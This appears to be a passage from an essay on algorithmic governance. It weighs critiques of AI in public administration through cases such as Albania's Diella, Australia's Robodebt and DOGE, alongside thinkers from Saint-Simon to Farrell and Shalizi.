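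Journalists have questioned the project itself. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a cover for a scheme to embezzle funds. The 24 Orë headline *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim* relays a report by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative reporters, that the agency which created Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders and cooperation with a criminal group. An investigation does not prove guilt, and even a conviction would not show how the software evaluates bids. But Albania can keep corruptible officials from controlling tenders only if it can trust the people who build and maintain the system.

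## The case against, and the evidence on each disputed point

The journalists who question Diella distrust the people behind the software. Other critics reject all algorithmic governance, the use of computer systems to make or carry out public decisions, and some trace it to Saint-Simon.

### Saint-Simon or Veblen

In *La dialectique ou l'organisation*, Ouellet (2021) argues that since the 1950s AI has helped to move sovereignty from the state to large organisations, as computer code takes the place of law. He begins with a Veronese ceiling painting in the Doge's Palace in Venice, in which Minerva holds a spider's web. The philosopher Pierre Musso reads the web as a symbol of the network, which he considers the basis of the Saint-Simonian picture of the industrial revolution, and Ouellet extends this reading to AI.

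The French critics of technology who publish as Pièces et main d'œuvre argue more bluntly that Saint-Simon drew analogies between physiological, economic and geographical networks, and derived from them plans for scientists to direct the world. They say his descendants, "conscious or unconscious", have since renamed his doctrine positivism, scientific socialism or cybernetics. The claim about descendants is nearly impossible to refute, since an unconscious descendant need never have read him. Both arguments also concern networks and engineers more than the formula.

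Other critics trace these ideas to sources other than Saint-Simon. Supiot (2015), in *La gouvernance par les nombres*, describes an old Western dream of harmony through calculation, which Soviet planning and Taylorism (the minute division of factory work) revived. Anton Cebalo, in *Technocracy 2.0* (The Brooklyn Rail, February 2026), traces Silicon Valley's politics to the American economist Thorstein Veblen. In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), Veblen wanted a "soviet of technicians" to take over industry from businessmen, who he thought did not understand the system they ran. Howard Scott turned the idea into a mass movement during the Depression. His organisation, Technocracy Incorporated, wanted to put boards of experts in charge of a few giant state-owned industries, replace money with energy vouchers and abolish all political parties.

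Cebalo acknowledges that Bell called Saint-Simon the first technocrat, but replies that technocracy became a movement with a material basis only after modern industry had developed. But Saint-Simon's disciples also had a movement, which included engineers and had its own church. Today's technology executives also resemble Saint-Simon's industrials more than Veblen's engineers in their attitude to capitalism. Cebalo himself observes that they don't want to replace it and see themselves as the elite who will steer it. Veblen wanted to remove the capitalists, whereas Saint-Simon's plan gave the richest entrepreneurs a chamber of parliament.

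Elon Musk's grandfather belonged to the Canadian branch of the technocracy movement, but Cebalo concedes that today's executives may never have heard of the movement. Neither he nor the French critics show that anyone passed the idea down to these executives, so the objections to it cannot depend on a historical link.

### Are political questions technical once people agree on ends?

Isaiah Berlin conceded more to Saint-Simon than most critics do. In his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, with which Kafka opens *The Administration of Things*, Berlin said that where people agree on ends, the only questions left are about means, and these are technical, "capable of being settled by experts or machines". But he objected that people do not agree on ends. Anyone who expects politics to turn into technology must therefore be counting on some enormous event to make them agree, such as the proletarian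 revolution or the final triumph of reason. In 1964 the political philosopher Leo Strauss set a stricter condition, that the government of men could wither away only if every member of society were perfectly rational.

Saint-Simon thought people already agreed on the goal, because he assumed everyone wanted prosperity. But people who share a goal can still face choices that calculation cannot settle. In *Governance by numbers in the modern day*, Supiot, a jurist, recalls an early dispute about governing by probabilities, over whether the state should make smallpox inoculation compulsory. Compulsion would defeat the disease, but the inoculation itself would kill some people. Most enlightened thinkers of the time were ready to decide by the figures. According to Supiot, d'Alembert was the only philosopher who objected, on the ground that calculations from imperfect data cannot resolve human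 problems. Better data would weaken that objection but would not settle whether a state may cause a few deaths to prevent many more.

Farrell and Shalizi, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, apply the argument to the civil service. They dispute the suggestion by Bullock and colleagues that AGI agents could weigh trade-offs dispassionately, with logic and statistics. They argue that officials at every level choose between goals that have no common measure, and that optimisation cannot make such choices. Two of their examples come from a 1958 book by Herbert Simon and two co-authors. The Work Projects Administration, which employed people on public works during the Depression, had to choose between immediate help for the unemployed and "pump priming", spending meant to restart the wider economy. The War Production Board, which directed American industry in the Second World War,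 had to weigh military needs against civilian ones.

Suppose the Work Projects Administration could spend the same money on road repairs or on a dam. The repairs would employ 1,000 people this month. The dam would employ only 600, but it would do more to revive private industry because it needs more steel and cement. A computer can rule out any project that does worse than these on both counts. To choose between the repairs and the dam, it has to maximise something like *w* × relief + (1 − *w*) × recovery, where *w* is the weight given to relief. The data don't determine *w*, so somebody has to choose it before the computer can calculate the answer.

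Voters could in principle choose the weights, which is roughly what Bullock and colleagues mean by letting voters set the goals. But an election settles very few of the weights, and officials discover new conflicts as they apply a policy. Goals also have to become numbers before a machine can pursue them, and the numbers are often poor substitutes. Farrell and Shalizi mention Netflix researchers who tried to train systems to produce good art and measured its quality by the hours viewers spent on it.

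Farrell and Shalizi object that if a language model balanced several goals, nobody would have a general way to measure how well it had done. This argument does not depend on how capable the AI is, so it would still apply if later models fixed the failings they complain about in current ones. But it proves less than they want it to. Human officials, including the men who ran the War Production Board, have no common measure for their goals either, and they choose anyway. Their examples do show that such choices are political whoever makes them. Berlin therefore conceded too much, because agreement on ends removes politics only if there is a single end, and public agencies hardly ever have just one.

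### Can anyone administer things without governing people?

The French sociologist Raymond Aron thought the totalitarian regimes had answered this. To administer all objects, he wrote in a passage that Kafka quotes, "you must control all individuals at the same time". Maoist China, where officials were nominally administering grain, is evidence for his view. Farrell and Shalizi recount that provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. But Aron's claim concerns states that try to administer everything, and it doesn't follow that a state that runs the railways must control everybody.

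Grain also provides a milder case. Traders in nineteenth-century Chicago created a national market by sorting grain into a few broad grades, so that buyers no longer had to inspect it. Farrell and Shalizi, drawing on the historian William Cronon, describe how the owners of the grain elevators bought from farmers, then mixed in just enough good grain to lift poor grain into a better-paid grade. Farmers felt robbed, but they struggled to organise against a scheme that looked technical. Although nobody had given them an order, a rule about things had determined what share of the price they received.

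Deutscher defended the formula with the image of a policeman's baton, which can direct traffic instead of breaking up a demonstration. Kafka objects that the traffic policeman still holds the baton, so even the most innocuous administration works through an implied threat of violence. Kafka is right about the threat, but Deutscher is still partly right, because a driver who has to wait at a junction loses much less than a striker who has to go home. His distinction is between two uses of force, though, so it doesn't show that administration can do without force.

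Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, shows how matching records can lead to demands on people. The welfare agency compared the earnings claimants had reported with those employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax figures usually covered a year, so the agency often spread the annual total evenly over 26 fortnights.

A casual worker might have no shifts for half a year, claim benefits, and then earn 26,000 dollars from the same employer in the other half. Averaging her earnings over the year gives 1,000 dollars a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which she truthfully reported earning nothing. The agency would ask her to explain the discrepancy. If she could not, perhaps because she had not kept her payslips, it would treat the supposed overpayment as a debt.

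In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)*, the 2021 judgment approving a settlement, the Federal Court of Australia said the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about 751 million dollars from some 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

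Robodebt used division rather than AI, so it is no guide to how well a modern system would estimate someone's income. It is good evidence about the Saint-Simonian formula, because the agency moved from administration to government within a single procedure. It compared two databases, which is administration in Engels's sense, and then demanded money under threat of debt collection, which is government. A more accurate estimate would have produced fewer false demands, but issuing them would still have been government.

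A defender of automation could instead distinguish AI that governs society from AI that only completes a task, such as driving a car. That distinction is clear enough for one car whose passenger has chosen the destination, but it is harder to draw inside a government. Drafting a letter and dividing an income by 26 are both tasks. Robodebt became a way of governing because officials attached a legal demand to the result and left the recipient to disprove it. Whether a system governs therefore depends less on the task it performs than on whether a person who disputes the result can get an official to change it.

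Some systems influence people without demanding anything of them. Ouellet discusses these in another 2021 article, *Pour une théorie critique de la gouvernance algorithmique et de l'intelligence artificielle*, whose argument does not rely on Saint-Simon. He quotes Antoinette Rouvroy, who describes a kind of government that runs on raw data and arranges in advance what people can do. It acts on them through alerts that trigger reflexes, without appealing to their understanding or will. Ouellet's everyday example is a website designed to steer visitors towards one link and away from another. On Kafka's reading of Comte, this is closer to the 1822 wording than to Engels's, because here things govern people.

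### Who controls the administrators?

In December 1948, when hardly any computers existed, the Dominican friar and logician Dominique Dubarle reviewed Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* for Le Monde and gave the last third of his article to a future "governing machine" (*machine à gouverner*). As Triclot (2010) explains in *La machine à gouverner*, the machine would collect data on production and markets, allow for people's average psychological reactions and the effects of the state's own policies, and compare the likely outcomes. Guided by game theory, the state would become the shrewdest player in every field and the only one able to coordinate the rest. Anyone who played against it would have to choose between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with the plan, and the state could force that choice simply by playing the game, without outside violence.

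Dubarle did not use the formula in the passages that Triclot quotes, and he was horrified by what he described. In his account, the masses would enjoy a "statistical happiness", in a world worse than hell for anyone who saw it clearly. Less than two years later he was much calmer, and wrote in the journal *Esprit* that the resources for a scientifically effective government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

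Hannah Arendt's and Daniel Bell's fears did not depend on such a machine. Arendt wrote in *On Revolution* that Engels's prediction was coming true in the mass societies of her day, where the administration of things was replacing politics even though classes still existed. She thought such politics could interest only a cook, or at best "mediocre minds". Late in life she still called the administration of things an awful idea, though she granted that somebody has to keep the world from going to pieces. Bell warned, in a line Kafka also quotes, that "things ride men" as technocratic society develops. Both fears are relevant to control, because people who believe that only technical questions are left have little reason to watch those who answer them.

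DOGE, the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk led in the US government in 2025, is the nearest thing to a recent test. Farrell and Shalizi report that speculation about AGI helped inspire it, and that it used language models and AI agents for a variety of open-ended tasks, "often very badly". Their evidence comes from the press, including a Wired article by David Gilbert and Vittoria Elliott, *DOGE Put a College Student in Charge of Using AI to Rewrite Regulations*. Shortly after Donald Trump's re-election, one of the two asked a person close to DOGE whether firing large numbers of experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it would not matter, since AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of the posts then anyway. Even if that forecast were right, the government would have been without those experts until AGI arrived.

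That is one unnamed person's opinion, and Farrell and Shalizi themselves say that the cuts had many causes. The press reports support the narrower but still worrying conclusion that unelected people could apply AI to the rules that govern everyone else. Cebalo adds that Musk left without achieving the savings he promised.

Control can also pass to suppliers. Bertolucci argues in *L'État Sous Algorithme* that systems steered by private companies are gradually absorbing public institutions, faster and more widely than earlier management reforms did. He calls the new power an "algocracy". Cebalo's main American example is the data company Palantir, which supplies immigration enforcement, the military and the tax authority. He counts it among the few contractors that escaped the administration's cost-cutting.

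Farrell and Shalizi doubt that anyone will gain the mastery that Dubarle imagined. When China's leaders judged provincial officials by economic growth, the officials learned to doctor the figures. If the leaders turn to reports written by language models, the officials can doctor the documents that the models read. People who fear repression also hide their discontent, which leaves the state with little data from which to predict unrest. Farrell and Shalizi offer only a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using AI will be harder to control than critics fear and supporters hope. If they are right, a dictator has less to gain from such a bureaucracy, but elected governments will struggle to control it too.

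Hughes's answer is democratic oversight by citizens with their own monitoring software. But that software may miss what matters most. Farrell and Shalizi cite the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who argued in 2024 that automated analysis of public comments finds the common themes but tends to lose the rare, unexpected comment from which officials would have learned something new. Citizens also need to be able to say what a system is doing to them, which Chicago's farmers found hard even with a system as simple as a grading scheme.

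Robodebt's victims could say what was wrong, but the government kept relying on averaging alone for about four years after the scheme began. It stopped in November 2019, when it was facing a test case in the Federal Court. This supports Hughes's view that oversight is needed, but the effective check was a court with the power to declare a debt unlawful.
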